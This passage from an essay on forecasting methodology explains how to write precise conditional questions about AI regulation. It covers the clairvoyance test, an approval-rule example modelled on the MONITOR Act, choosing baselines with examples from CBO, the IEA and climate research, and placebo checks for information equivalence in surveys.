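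Companies can also do more than a government requires. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It gradually restored access after negotiations. A forecaster who assumed Anthropic would do only what the order required would have expected Americans to keep access.

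An announcement is weaker evidence than any of these conditions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 forecasting questions. When the question was whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always no. Several of their questions show how to define enactment precisely, such as whether a British sentencing bill would receive Royal Assent by 31 December 2025, or whether the EU would publish a regulation on scrapped vehicles in its *Official Journal* by the same date.

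### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check this kind of wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but cannot read the question writer's mind. The wording passes the *clairvoyance test* if the clairvoyant could tell whether the event happened without asking what any of the words meant. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, also used an imaginary clairvoyant to define the value of information as the amount a decision-maker should pay for the clairvoyant's answer.

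"AI companies test their models adequately in 2027" fails the test, because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what "adequately" meant. "By 1 March 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an outside organisation's test report for every model they released in 2027" comes much closer to passing. The clairvoyant might still ask whether a small update counts as a new model, which the question writer could settle by adding a definition.

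The test is useful even for policies that nobody ever adopts. Forecasters still need to know what they are assuming, even if no one has to rule on whether the policy came into force.

The condition "a leading lab pauses frontier training" can cover very different events. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. On an ordinary reading, that 11-day pause meets the condition. But someone asked in August how a pause would affect the risk of catastrophe might have pictured a government stopping all the leading companies for a year, and their forecast would have been of little use for judging what OpenAI did. A better condition might be that a US federal order stops every company from training models with more than 10²⁶ operations for at least 180 consecutive days. A voluntary pause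 by one company is also worth asking about, but in a separate question.

Precise wording in the 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) excluded the US government's directive to Anthropic. The question covered only restrictions on a system's first public release, and the median expert put the chance of one at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The government issued the directive two days after the survey closed on 10 June. The institute ruled that it did not count because both models were already on the market. It would have counted if the question had asked about restricting access to a model.

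The panelists who expected a restriction to come late had anticipated the distinction. They argued that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, rather than its first publication. The institute's criterion suits a company that wants to know whether a government might stop a launch. It would be less useful to a minister who wanted to know whether withdrawing a dangerous model reduces harm, since the directive led to such a withdrawal.

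### Abaluck's template

In his proposal for regulating AI, Abaluck says forecasts should be as specific as contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets where traders' money depends on the wording. He provides a five-part template and fills it in for a biological disaster involving a future OpenAI model.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to outside programmers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
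| Outcome and severity | A biological incident, with AI assistance, kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | By 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The template is a good starting point because it makes the question writer define the condition as carefully as the outcome. Abaluck would also use it for more frequent events, such as model releases and minor security incidents, to check whether the forecasters are reliable.

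The clairvoyance test shows where the example needs more work. The example names three enhanced safeguards as illustrations: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk queries, and giving different customers different levels of access. OpenAI could adopt or omit each one, which makes eight combinations. The example clearly includes a release with none of them and excludes one with all three, but it leaves the other six combinations open. The question writer could settle this by adding "without any of the following".

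Because the end date is fixed, the time attackers have to use GPT-7 during the forecast period depends on when OpenAI releases it. They would have one year if it came out on 31 May 2028 and two if it came out a year earlier. Forecasters who expect different release dates will therefore give different probabilities even if they agree about how dangerous the model is each month. Ending the period 12 months after release would fix this and match the horizons of one to twelve months elsewhere in the proposal.

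The causal condition is harder to fix. A clairvoyant who knew everything that would happen might still not know what would have happened if the attackers had lacked access to GPT-7. The writer could replace the condition with a fact, such as a named panel of biosecurity specialists concluding that the model contributed substantially. Forecasters would then have to predict the panel's judgement as well as the disaster.

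The template's requirement that GPT-7 be a cause can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose OpenAI withholds GPT-7 and the attackers use a rival's model instead. The disaster would not count, so withholding GPT-7 would appear to have prevented it. A question about a policy's effect should count the harm whichever model the attackers use.

Abaluck argues that forecasts of how a regulation would change the risk are more relevant to decisions than the forecasts in the template, but depend heavily on the regulation's details. The proposal therefore relies on forecasts of the risk if companies continue on their present course. Abaluck acknowledges that these can show that governments need to act, but not what they should do. To help governments choose between laws, the question has to include the details of those laws.

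### How often careful questions fail

Even professional question writers regularly produce questions that nobody can resolve. Metaculus, a leading forecasting site, has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Their automated system wrote 14,073 draft questions and kept about one in nine. AI agents checked each draft for ambiguity, quality and whether another agent could find the answer, and rejected any that fell short of the top rating on any of the three. An expert checked a random 100 of the surviving questions and annulled three. The researchers estimate a failure rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The system may well be better than Metaculus's writers, but the interval includes Metaculus's 8%, so there may be no difference.

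The three questions failed because the data needed to resolve them was missing, not because they described the event vaguely. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the necessary figures. A question can therefore pass the clairvoyance test and still fail, because the people resolving it know much less than a clairvoyant. Forecasting sites write *resolution criteria* for this reason, setting out how to decide whether an event has occurred and which sources to use. In a separate check, professional forecasters rated 149 of the system's questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

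Conditional questions have more parts that can go wrong. Comparing a policy with a baseline requires defining the policy, the baseline and the outcome. If each part independently had an 8% chance of failing, at least one would fail about 22% of the time. The real figure for AI policy could be higher, since the questions in the study had to resolve within about three months and many AI forecasts run for years. Bosse and colleagues describe questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" as perhaps the most promising extension of their system.

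They also found it especially hard to confirm that something had *not* happened when the news would not have covered it. Full compliance is often hard to confirm for this reason. To confirm that no company has secretly trained a model above the legal limit, someone would have to inspect every company. A question about whether the regulator's annual report records any violations is easier to resolve, although the answer also depends on how thoroughly the regulator looks.

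### Three policies in place of "pragmatic mitigations"

The phrase "pragmatic mitigations" in the MIT scenario can give way to several definite policies. One can follow the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. A question about that policy might read:

> Suppose the President signs a federal law by 30 June 2027 that sets up an AI office in the Commerce Department. From 1 January 2028 until at least 31 December 2030, no company may release a covered model in the United States without the office's written approval. A covered model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later training. A company releases a model when it first gives access to anyone other than its own staff, contractors and testers. Models released before 1 January 2028 need no approval. Before applying for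 approval, a company must have the model tested by an independent organisation that the office has licensed. The office may refuse any model it judges too dangerous, and the company must wait for a decision however long it takes. A company that breaks the rule must pay 5% of its worldwide annual revenue. States may keep stricter laws. It is up to you to judge how well the office works, how far companies comply, and how companies, criminals and other governments respond. How likely is it that, between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2030, a single attack kills more than a million people or does more than $100 billion of damage, and a US government investigation finds that the attackers used an AI model to plan it or carry it out?

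The words "too dangerous" pass the clairvoyance test here, though they normally would not, because they describe a power that the law gives the office, and a clairvoyant could tell whether the office has that power. Congress would not control how officials used the power, so forecasters should average over the ways they might use it.

The rule about earlier models comes from the LEAP case. Without it, some forecasters would assume that the office could withdraw models already on sale. The word "single" is needed because many small attacks could otherwise add up to $100 billion. The laws differ on this point. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the state laws count only harm from a single incident as catastrophic, while the draft federal bill has no such limit.

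The approval rule can be compared with two other policies. An audit rule would require outside checks but give nobody the power to block a release. A growth limit would restrict how quickly companies scale up their models. All three have the same dates, coverage, fine and outcome, so that differences between the forecasts come from what each policy requires.

| | Audit rule | Approval rule | Growth limit |
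|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Hire an outside auditor and publish the report within 90 days of release | Have the model tested and get written approval before release | Train no model with more than twice the operations of its largest model from earlier years |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | The Commerce Department office | Nobody, if the company kept to the limit |
| If testing runs late | The release goes ahead | The company waits | No test is needed |
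| Similar real measure | A White House task force's deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers to hire outside auditors | MONITOR Act | A power in the SAFE AI Act to limit growth in capabilities or inputs |

The approval rule matches the main features of the MONITOR Act that Hashim and colleagues describe: approval before release, a new regulator in the Commerce Department, testing by independent organisations and no override of stronger state laws. The computing threshold comes from the original FRONTIER Act. The dates, the fine and the unlimited waiting time are invented for the example. A survey meant to inform a vote on the MONITOR Act should replace all of these with the bill's own terms and give the date of the version it uses.

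Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. "The government approves new models" could therefore describe existing practice, so the question has to say that a statute requires approval. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to impose growth limits but would not impose them itself. If CAISI might never use that power, a forecast conditional on growth limits would be too optimistic as a forecast for the Act.

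### What precision costs

The more details a condition contains, the less likely it is to be met. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress passes some law on advanced AI by the middle of 2027. If the question specifies eight details, and each independently has a 70% chance of matching the law, the chance that Congress passes a law matching all eight is 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or 1.7%. Researchers who wanted to check forecasts against 20 such laws would need to ask more than 1,100 questions like this. They could loosen some of the details, for example by specifying a fine of *at least* 5% of revenue, but each change would make the condition cover more versions of the policy.

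Congress may also pass something slightly different from the policy in the question, even under the same name, because sponsors revise their bills. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, but by December Representative Lori Trahan had revised it and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for comments when they published their outline. A precise forecast for an early draft can mislead readers who assume it applies to the final law.

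Detailed policies also make surveys longer. An expert who rated all 24 risks in the MIT study had to give 240 numbers. Replacing "pragmatic mitigations" with three policies would raise that to 480, and the expert would also have to read and remember the policies. Most of the extra effort would be wasted, since an approval rule for advanced models has little to do with the energy use of data centres. Researchers can reduce the work by asking about each policy only for the risks it might affect, and by giving each respondent a random subset of the policies.

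Numbers in the description can also *anchor* respondents, as the MIT researchers feared, by drawing their estimates towards those figures. Someone who has just read about a 5% fine may give a probability nearer 5%, although the fine and the probability measure different things. To check for this, researchers could describe the fine as "5% of revenue" to half of the respondents and as "one twentieth of revenue" to the other half. If the two groups gave clearly different forecasts, the wording would be influencing them.

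These drawbacks are a reason to be selective about detail. A feature of the policy needs to be in the question if changing it could move the forecast across the break-even point. For example, the question needs to include whether the regulator's failure to answer counts as approval, since changing that could easily move the forecast far enough. It can probably leave out the name of the regulator's office.

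For most decisions, a small set of policies like the three above is the best compromise. It shows forecasters real alternatives and gives the decision-maker a separate figure for each. When legislators have settled on a general approach but are still arguing over its details, researchers can start from one policy and change one feature at a time. With eight features that each have two settings, this takes nine policies (the original and eight variations) instead of all 256 combinations. For the approval rule, one useful variation would have government staff test models instead of independent organisations, and another would extend the rule to models that companies use only internally.

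Changing one feature at a time can miss how features work together. Suppose forecasters put the risk at 12% under a testing rule whose regulator has few staff and no power to block releases. A company may release its model if the regulator misses a deadline. Adding the power to block lowers the risk only to 11%, because the regulator rarely finishes in time to use it. Adding staff instead also lowers it only to 11%, because the regulator finishes its tests but cannot act on the results. Summing the two effects would suggest 10% with both changes, but forecasters might put the risk at 7%. Researchers should therefore ask for forecasts on a few combinations in which one feature seems to depend on another.

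When a bank or anyone else needs an average over versions of the law, researchers can give every respondent the same probabilities for the laws Congress might pass. For example, they might say that any law that passes has a 60% chance of being the audit rule, 30% of being the approval rule and 10% of being the growth limit. A forecaster who expects risks of 9%, 6% and 5% under the three policies should then answer 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 5, or 7.7%. Using the same probabilities keeps respondents from giving different answers because they pictured different laws.

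It is better still to collect the three forecasts separately and let the researchers average them. If the approval rule then gains support in Congress and the probabilities change to 20%, 70% and 10%, the researchers can update the answer to 6.5% without running another survey.

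## Choosing the world to compare with

However carefully a question describes a policy, its answer is only one of the two forecasts needed to estimate the policy's effect. The other is the forecast for the baseline, which question writers usually describe in far fewer words. The question about an approval rule for advanced AI models ran to more than 200 words, but the alternative to such a rule is often described only as "otherwise" or "business as usual", which forecasters can interpret in at least four ways.

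### Four baselines

| Baseline | What forecasters assume | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | Governments and companies carry on as they were on the survey date and add nothing | Estimating how much risk is left for new policies to deal with |
| Current law as written | Laws already passed start, change and expire on the dates they give, and nobody passes any more | Measuring many bills against one benchmark |
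| Expected future | Nothing in particular: forecasters allow for every likely policy, including the approval rule | Planning by people who have no say over the rule |
| Rule not adopted | The approval rule does not take effect within a stated period, and forecasters judge everything else | Deciding whether to adopt the rule |

Current law and existing practice differ in timing and in how they treat voluntary measures. A law that Congress passed last month and that takes effect next year is part of current law, but a forecaster who assumes that everyone carries on as before might leave it out. A company's own safety rules are part of existing practice, but no law stops the company from dropping them. "Business as usual" in the MIT survey comes closest to no new policy, but its wording leaves unclear whether a company that starts obeying an existing law is continuing its practices or adding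 to them.

The choice of baseline can reverse a decision. Suppose forecasters put the risk of a catastrophic attack at 1% with the approval rule. They put it at 4% with no new policy, 3.5% under current law, 3% if Congress rejects the rule but other measures go ahead, and 2% when they allow for everything that might happen. The rule then appears to reduce the risk by 3, 2.5, 2 or 1 percentage points, respectively. If the rule must reduce the risk by at least 1.5 points to be worthwhile, a government would reject it using the last baseline but adopt it using any of the others.

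For that decision the right figure is 2 points. The 4% and 3.5% forecasts leave out new state laws and company safeguards that the forecasters expect, while the 1% forecast includes them, so subtracting 1% from either one counts the effect of those measures as an effect of the approval rule. The two worlds need the same assumptions about everything except the policy and its consequences, so researchers who hold other policies fixed have to do so in both. Even then the answer may differ from 2 points, because the rule could prevent more attacks if state laws weren't already preventing some of them.

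### How an ordinary forecast dilutes the effect

Organisers often have an ordinary forecast of a risk already. To estimate a policy's effect, they can ask for a second forecast that assumes the policy, then subtract one from the other. Karger and colleagues describe this approach in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023. Forecasters would estimate that chance, then estimate it again assuming that the United States doubles its funding for the World Health Organization in 2021 and 2022. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the ordinary forecast may already include some chance that the United States increases the funding, which complicates the comparison.

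The size of the resulting error is easy to derive. Let p₁ be the risk with the policy, p₀ the risk without it and q the chance that the policy happens anyway. Assume also that adoption carries no other information, so that learning of it would not change a forecaster's view of the danger in any other way. (This fails when governments act because a risk is high.) The ordinary forecast is then an average of the two worlds:

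ordinary forecast = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Subtracting it from the forecast under the policy gives

measured contrast = p₁ − [q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀] = (1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀)

If the risk is 1% under the policy and 3% without it, and the policy has an even chance of adoption, the ordinary forecast is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%. Comparing the forecast under the policy with the ordinary forecast shows a reduction of 1 percentage point, which is half the true reduction of 2 points.

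The dilution is worst for the policies most likely to pass. A policy that removes 2 points of risk and has a 50% chance of adoption appears to remove 1 point. A weaker policy that removes 1.5 points but has only a 10% chance of adoption appears to remove 1.35, so it ranks higher. A bill's measured effect also shrinks as the bill becomes more likely to pass. If the chance of passage rises from 20% to 80%, a 2-point effect appears to fall from 1.6 points to 0.4, although nobody has learned anything about how well the bill would work.

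In principle, researchers can ask forecasters for q and divide the measured contrast by 1 − q. This works tolerably well at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.9 it multiplies every rounding error by ten, and a forecaster who rounds to the nearest half point could report no effect.

The diluted figure is correct for a campaign group that could guarantee the policy's adoption. The group would reduce the risk by only 1 point on average, because half the time the policy would have been adopted without the campaign. It is a mistake to give the same figure to the government that is deciding whether to adopt the policy.

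### Not now, or not at all

The footnote by Karger and colleagues suggests a remedy. Organisers could add a third question, about the risk if the policy does *not* start immediately, and compare that answer with the forecast for immediate implementation.

This usually removes little of the dilution. Governments rarely adopt anything immediately, so "the policy does not start immediately" is almost certain to be true, and a forecast that assumes it will be close to the ordinary forecast. Most of q usually comes from later adoption, which the third question still allows. To exclude later adoption, the question has to specify how long the policy is not in force, for example "at no time before 2031".

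Whether to exclude later adoption depends on who is deciding and when. The baseline should leave out the chance that the decision-maker says yes, because that is the decision being made. If the choice is between acting now and waiting, the baseline should include the chance that somebody else adopts the policy later. Suppose Congress votes on the approval rule this year and, if it rejects the rule, there is a 40% chance that a later Congress passes it in time to achieve half of the 2-point reduction. The risk after a "no" vote is then 3 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 2, or 2.6%, so voting "yes" removes 1.6 points. A researcher studying how well the rule works should instead compare it with a world where it is never adopted, which gives a reduction of 2 points.

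### Why the policy should start at once

Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that a policy is implemented immediately, with everything else equal in the short run. Forecasters can then ignore the political circumstances that might lead to the policy and concentrate on its effects. Assuming an immediate start also lets them work from conditions they can already observe. Someone asked in March 2020 about a mask mandate starting in March 2021 would have had to imagine every state the pandemic might have reached by then, estimate the mandate's effect in each, and average the results.

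Few AI laws could take effect immediately. An approval office has to hire staff before it can approve anything, so a forecast that assumes a working office tomorrow describes a policy nobody can carry out. A workable compromise is to assume that the decision is immediate ("the President signs the bill tomorrow") but keep the start date set in the bill. Forecasters will still have to imagine the AI models that will exist in a year or two, but the people voting on the bill have to do that too.

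### How AI baselines move

A baseline described as "existing practices" changes whenever the practices do. The MIT panel answered between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's previous answers to save time, so a figure from early September could reach the final results unchanged. Three changes since then show how quickly such a figure can become outdated.

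On 29 September 2025 California enacted SB 53, its law on advanced AI. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists its main provisions: large developers must publish their safety frameworks, companies and the public get a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, whistleblowers get protection, and companies that break the rules face civil penalties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so experts answering in October knew about a law that no company yet had to obey. If they left it out of business as usual, their forecasts are now too high by however much the law reduces the risk. The law also reduces what some future policies can add. For example, a federal law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks would have changed more before SB 53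 than it would today.

The European Union moved some of its baselines in the opposite direction. Its AI Act was due to apply strict rules to stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen CVs or assess loan applications, from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, during the MIT study's last round, the European Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the final dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the original deadline.

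A single EU law has moved two of the survey's 24 baselines in different directions. It delayed the rules on CV screening and loan decisions by 16 months, so a forecast of harm from discrimination that relied on the original timetable is probably too low. It also bans AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, from December 2026, so a forecast of harm from toxic content made before the ban may be too high.

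The third change involved no legislation. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it dropped this commitment, kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. They were less worried than others about the change, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because an escape clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. A forecaster who also thought a pause unlikely would hardly change a business-as-usual estimate of risk, while one who had relied on the commitment should raise it. A forecast based on current law would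 not change, since no law had required the commitment. By July Anthropic had released *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so a baseline that names the policy also needs to give the version.

An expected-future baseline changes less in response to such news. A forecaster who thought in September 2025 that the EU would probably delay its rules would already have allowed for most of the delay. Baselines tied to existing law or practice change abruptly, so researchers who use them should give the baseline's date and list the measures it includes.

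### Baseline rules in budgeting, energy and climate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects US federal revenue and spending over ten years. This projection, called the baseline, follows rules that come largely from statute and assumes that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. Congress measures bills against it, so every bill has the same starting point and CBO doesn't have to predict what politicians will do. CBO describes the baseline as "a neutral benchmark" rather than a forecast, in a passage quoted in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Better Budget Process Initiative*.

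The rule is weak when a law is due to expire. In 2025 Congress was considering whether to extend tax cuts from 2017 that were about to expire. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, gives two estimates for the same text of the bill's tax section. The section would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with CBO's baseline, in which the cuts expired. It would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion compared with a baseline that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted to reflect current tax policy.

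Both baselines distort the comparison in some way. A current-law baseline can include an expiry that few people expect. A current-policy baseline makes extending a temporary measure look free, which gives legislators a reason to pass expensive measures for a few years and then renew them. The EU's delay presents the same choice of baseline. It removes 16 months of protection from harm by stand-alone systems compared with the AI Act as written, but changes almost nothing compared with what companies were doing in July 2026, because the rules it delays did not yet apply.

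Even CBO's current-law baseline departs in several ways from what would happen if Congress passed no new laws, as the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* points out. Legislators changed the rules to make the baseline more useful. A current-law baseline for AI would need similar exceptions, such as assuming that a regulator keeps receiving its annual budget.

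The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes several scenarios instead of choosing one. Its Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in legislation and regulation. The IEA's *Context and scenario design* explains that the Stated Policies Scenario adds official strategies and measures that governments have formally proposed but not adopted. Readers can compare the two to see how far the outlook depends on proposals becoming law. The agency must judge which proposals are serious, and that judgement can attract political attention. It dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025, after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on that year's edition. The 2026 edition keeps the scenario, although Evans (2026), in *IEA*, observes that it amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon their plans.

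The difference between the two scenarios reflects both the proposed policies and different assumptions about how quickly new technology spreads, so it does not measure the effect of the policies alone. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) says that Current Policies should not be read as business as usual. In some parts of the energy system, clean technologies would continue to spread under business as usual, whereas this scenario assumes that weak infrastructure, shortages of finance and other obstacles slow them down. A survey on AI would have the same problem if its baseline had both weaker laws and faster AI progress than its policy world.

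Climate researchers have argued over the effects of mistaking an extreme scenario for a baseline. Many studies used the label "business as usual" for RCP8.5, a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop treating this worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended the scenario as neither problematic nor misleading. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label but thought this would settle little of substance.

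A high-emissions scenario is useful for studying what severe warming would do, but using it as the baseline for judging a policy exaggerates the benefit, because the policy gets credit for emission cuts that would have happened anyway. According to Mann's critical response, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Hausfather had earlier put warming under business as usual at about 3°C, while people typically cited 3–5°C from past projections. A policy that held warming to 2.5°C would prevent 0.5°C of warming compared with a 3°C baseline and 2.5°C compared with a 5°C baseline.

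The MIT survey's business-as-usual figures can be misread in the same way. They are conditional on nobody adding any AI safeguards before 2030, but governments and companies have already added some. The figures can still serve as a benchmark, but they are not forecasts of what will happen. Subtracting a forecast for one law from them would attribute the effects of all the other safeguards to that law.

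### A baseline for the approval rule

A member of Congress deciding how to vote on the approval rule needs to know what would happen if it failed. The matching baseline question could read:

> Suppose instead that the President has signed no such law by 30 June 2027. The attached list, dated 1 December 2026, gives the AI laws in force, those passed but not yet in force, and leading companies' published safety policies, with version numbers. It is up to you to judge which of these will last, what governments and companies will add, and whether Congress will pass an approval rule later. How likely is the same kind of attack between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2030?

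Forecasters should see the same list when they answer the question about the approval rule, so that both forecasts start from the same facts. A separate question should ask how likely Congress is to pass an approval rule after June 2027. Otherwise, a small difference between the two forecasts could mean either that forecasters expect little from the rule or that they expect Congress to adopt it soon anyway.

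## Whether respondents read a scenario the same way

The question about the approval rule and its baseline question describe a law, a fine and a list of existing policies. Respondents have to imagine everything else, including what happened before Congress voted and what other countries are doing. Two respondents can accept every word of both questions and still imagine different worlds when they make their forecasts. Researchers can't detect this from the forecasts alone, so they have to test for it.

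### How one detail changes beliefs about others

People fill the gaps in a description with whatever usually accompanies the details they are given. If they learn that an unnamed country is a democracy, they become more likely to think it is rich, mostly Christian and an ally of the United States. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed this in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, using an experiment on whether the public is less willing to attack democracies.

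In July 2015, researchers surveyed 3,080 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop. The researchers told a random half that the country was a democracy and the rest that it was not, then asked everyone whether they would support using military force against it. The difference between the groups' answers shows the effect of democracy only if both groups pictured countries that were otherwise alike.

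Dafoe and colleagues call this condition *information equivalence*. In symbols,

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

where Z is the version of the text that a respondent reads and B is what they believe about background facts that the stated feature does not affect. If the condition fails, the difference in answers mixes the effect of the stated feature with the effects of everything else that respondents inferred from it. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups of people alike but not the two countries they imagine.

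The researchers checked the condition with *placebo questions*, which ask about facts that should be the same in both versions. The ten questions covered the country's region, wealth, religion, race, oil reserves, military spending, and its alliance, trade, investment and joint military exercises with the United States. Each asked about the situation ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to think democracy had caused any difference. The two groups still gave significantly different answers to all ten. People who had read about a democracy assumed it had the features that real democracies tend to have. Answers about military spending differed least, as the researchers had predicted, because it has no clear connection with democracy.

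They also tried three remedies:

- Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about a country in the news, made almost no difference.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones. Large differences remained on region, religion, race, wealth and oil.
- A story in which chance decided the form of government worked best. An army officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the military took over, and in the other the president survived and so did the democracy.

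The path of a bullet is not evidence of a country's religion or oil reserves, so respondents had little reason to change their beliefs about either. Dafoe and colleagues call this design an *embedded natural experiment*. It produced more similar answers than the detailed description did, even on facts given explicitly in the detailed description.

In this case the original conclusion held. In every version, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination story. So a failed placebo test doesn't prove that a result is wrong, though it leaves the result open to another explanation. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers showed awareness of this problem in only 14% of them.

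### What people infer from an AI law

A respondent who has to assume that "a strict licensing law for advanced AI passes" may wonder why Congress acted, since the question doesn't give a reason. An AI system might recently have caused a disaster, or the United States and China might have agreed to restrain their companies together, so that American politicians no longer feared falling behind.

Suppose two respondents both put the risk of a catastrophe at 4% without the licensing law, and both believe the law would remove a quarter of any risk. If they assumed nothing else was different, each would answer 3% with the law. But one infers from the law's passage that there was a recent disaster, concludes that AI is twice as dangerous as it had seemed, and answers 6% (8% less a quarter). The other infers that there is cooperation with China, which would halve the danger, and answers 1.5% (2%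 less a quarter). Although they agree about the law's effect, their policy contrasts are +2 and −2.5 percentage points.

Neither respondent has reasoned badly, since strict laws often follow disasters. But the researcher cannot tell from their answers, 6% and 1.5%, that they disagree about what happened before the law passed.

Placebo questions would reveal whether respondents imagine different histories when they read about a world with a law and a world without it. A good placebo question is about something that the law could not have caused, but that affects the risk and that the wording might lead respondents to believe. For a law signed in June 2027, researchers could ask how likely it is that an AI-assisted attack had killed more than 100 people before that month and, separately, how likely it is that the United States and China had already signed an agreement on advanced AI. If the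 average answer about an attack is 30% in the world with the law and 10% in the world without it, respondents are comparing two different histories. A question about Chinese AI policy in 2029 would not work as a placebo, because the American law might have influenced that policy.

Researchers can also state background facts, such as that no AI-assisted attack has killed more than 100 people. As in the democracy experiment, this should help mainly with beliefs about the stated facts, and it can even make other differences worse. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of setting their scenario in the Middle East, where democracy and a Muslim majority are even less likely to go together than in the world as a whole. Specifying the region would therefore increase the difference in beliefs about religion. Similarly, respondents who learn that a strict AI law passed without any disaster may become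 more confident that there was a treaty, or that officials had seen secret evidence of danger.

In an embedded natural experiment for AI, the Senate might be evenly divided on the licensing bill, with the result depending on whether one senator's flight landed in time. The same events would then lead up to the vote in both versions. Both versions should also state how close everyone expected the vote to be, because respondents may otherwise infer different odds from the result. In an experiment on subsidised childcare, respondents learned that an employer gave out nursery places by lottery and that they had either won or lost. Winners and losers still held somewhat different beliefs about the employer, perhaps because nobody had told them how many places there were. Losers could suspect that the lottery was a publicity stunt with only a few places, while winners could suppose that there were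 many.

The Senate story also limits the forecast to laws that barely pass. A law with broad support might receive more money and be harder to repeal, so it might reduce risk more. This limitation matters little to a senator facing a close vote, but researchers should not apply the answer to a popular bill without saying so.

### Different readings in AI surveys

The MIT study of 24 AI risks included AI welfare, the risk that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering. Experts rated its severity on a scale covering ten areas of harm, none of which included harm to an AI system. The instructions were to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Saeri and colleagues report that experts found this difficult, and that several ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement about the risk. When the experts rated who was responsible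 for dealing with AI welfare, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans.

The researchers left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant. They could do this because they had collected written reasons along with the ratings. Without those reasons, it would have looked as if experts had considered the risk and dismissed it.

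A survey about how AI might lead to an existential catastrophe counted any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, highly capable AI would have prevented if somebody had built one. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that it was unclear whether respondents had understood this. One respondent remembered being unsure. The organisers guessed that most participants had never thought of such cases; if so, the effect on the results was probably small. The ambiguity would matter more in a survey about policy, because preventing a catastrophe caused by building AI requires very different action from preventing one caused by failing to build it.

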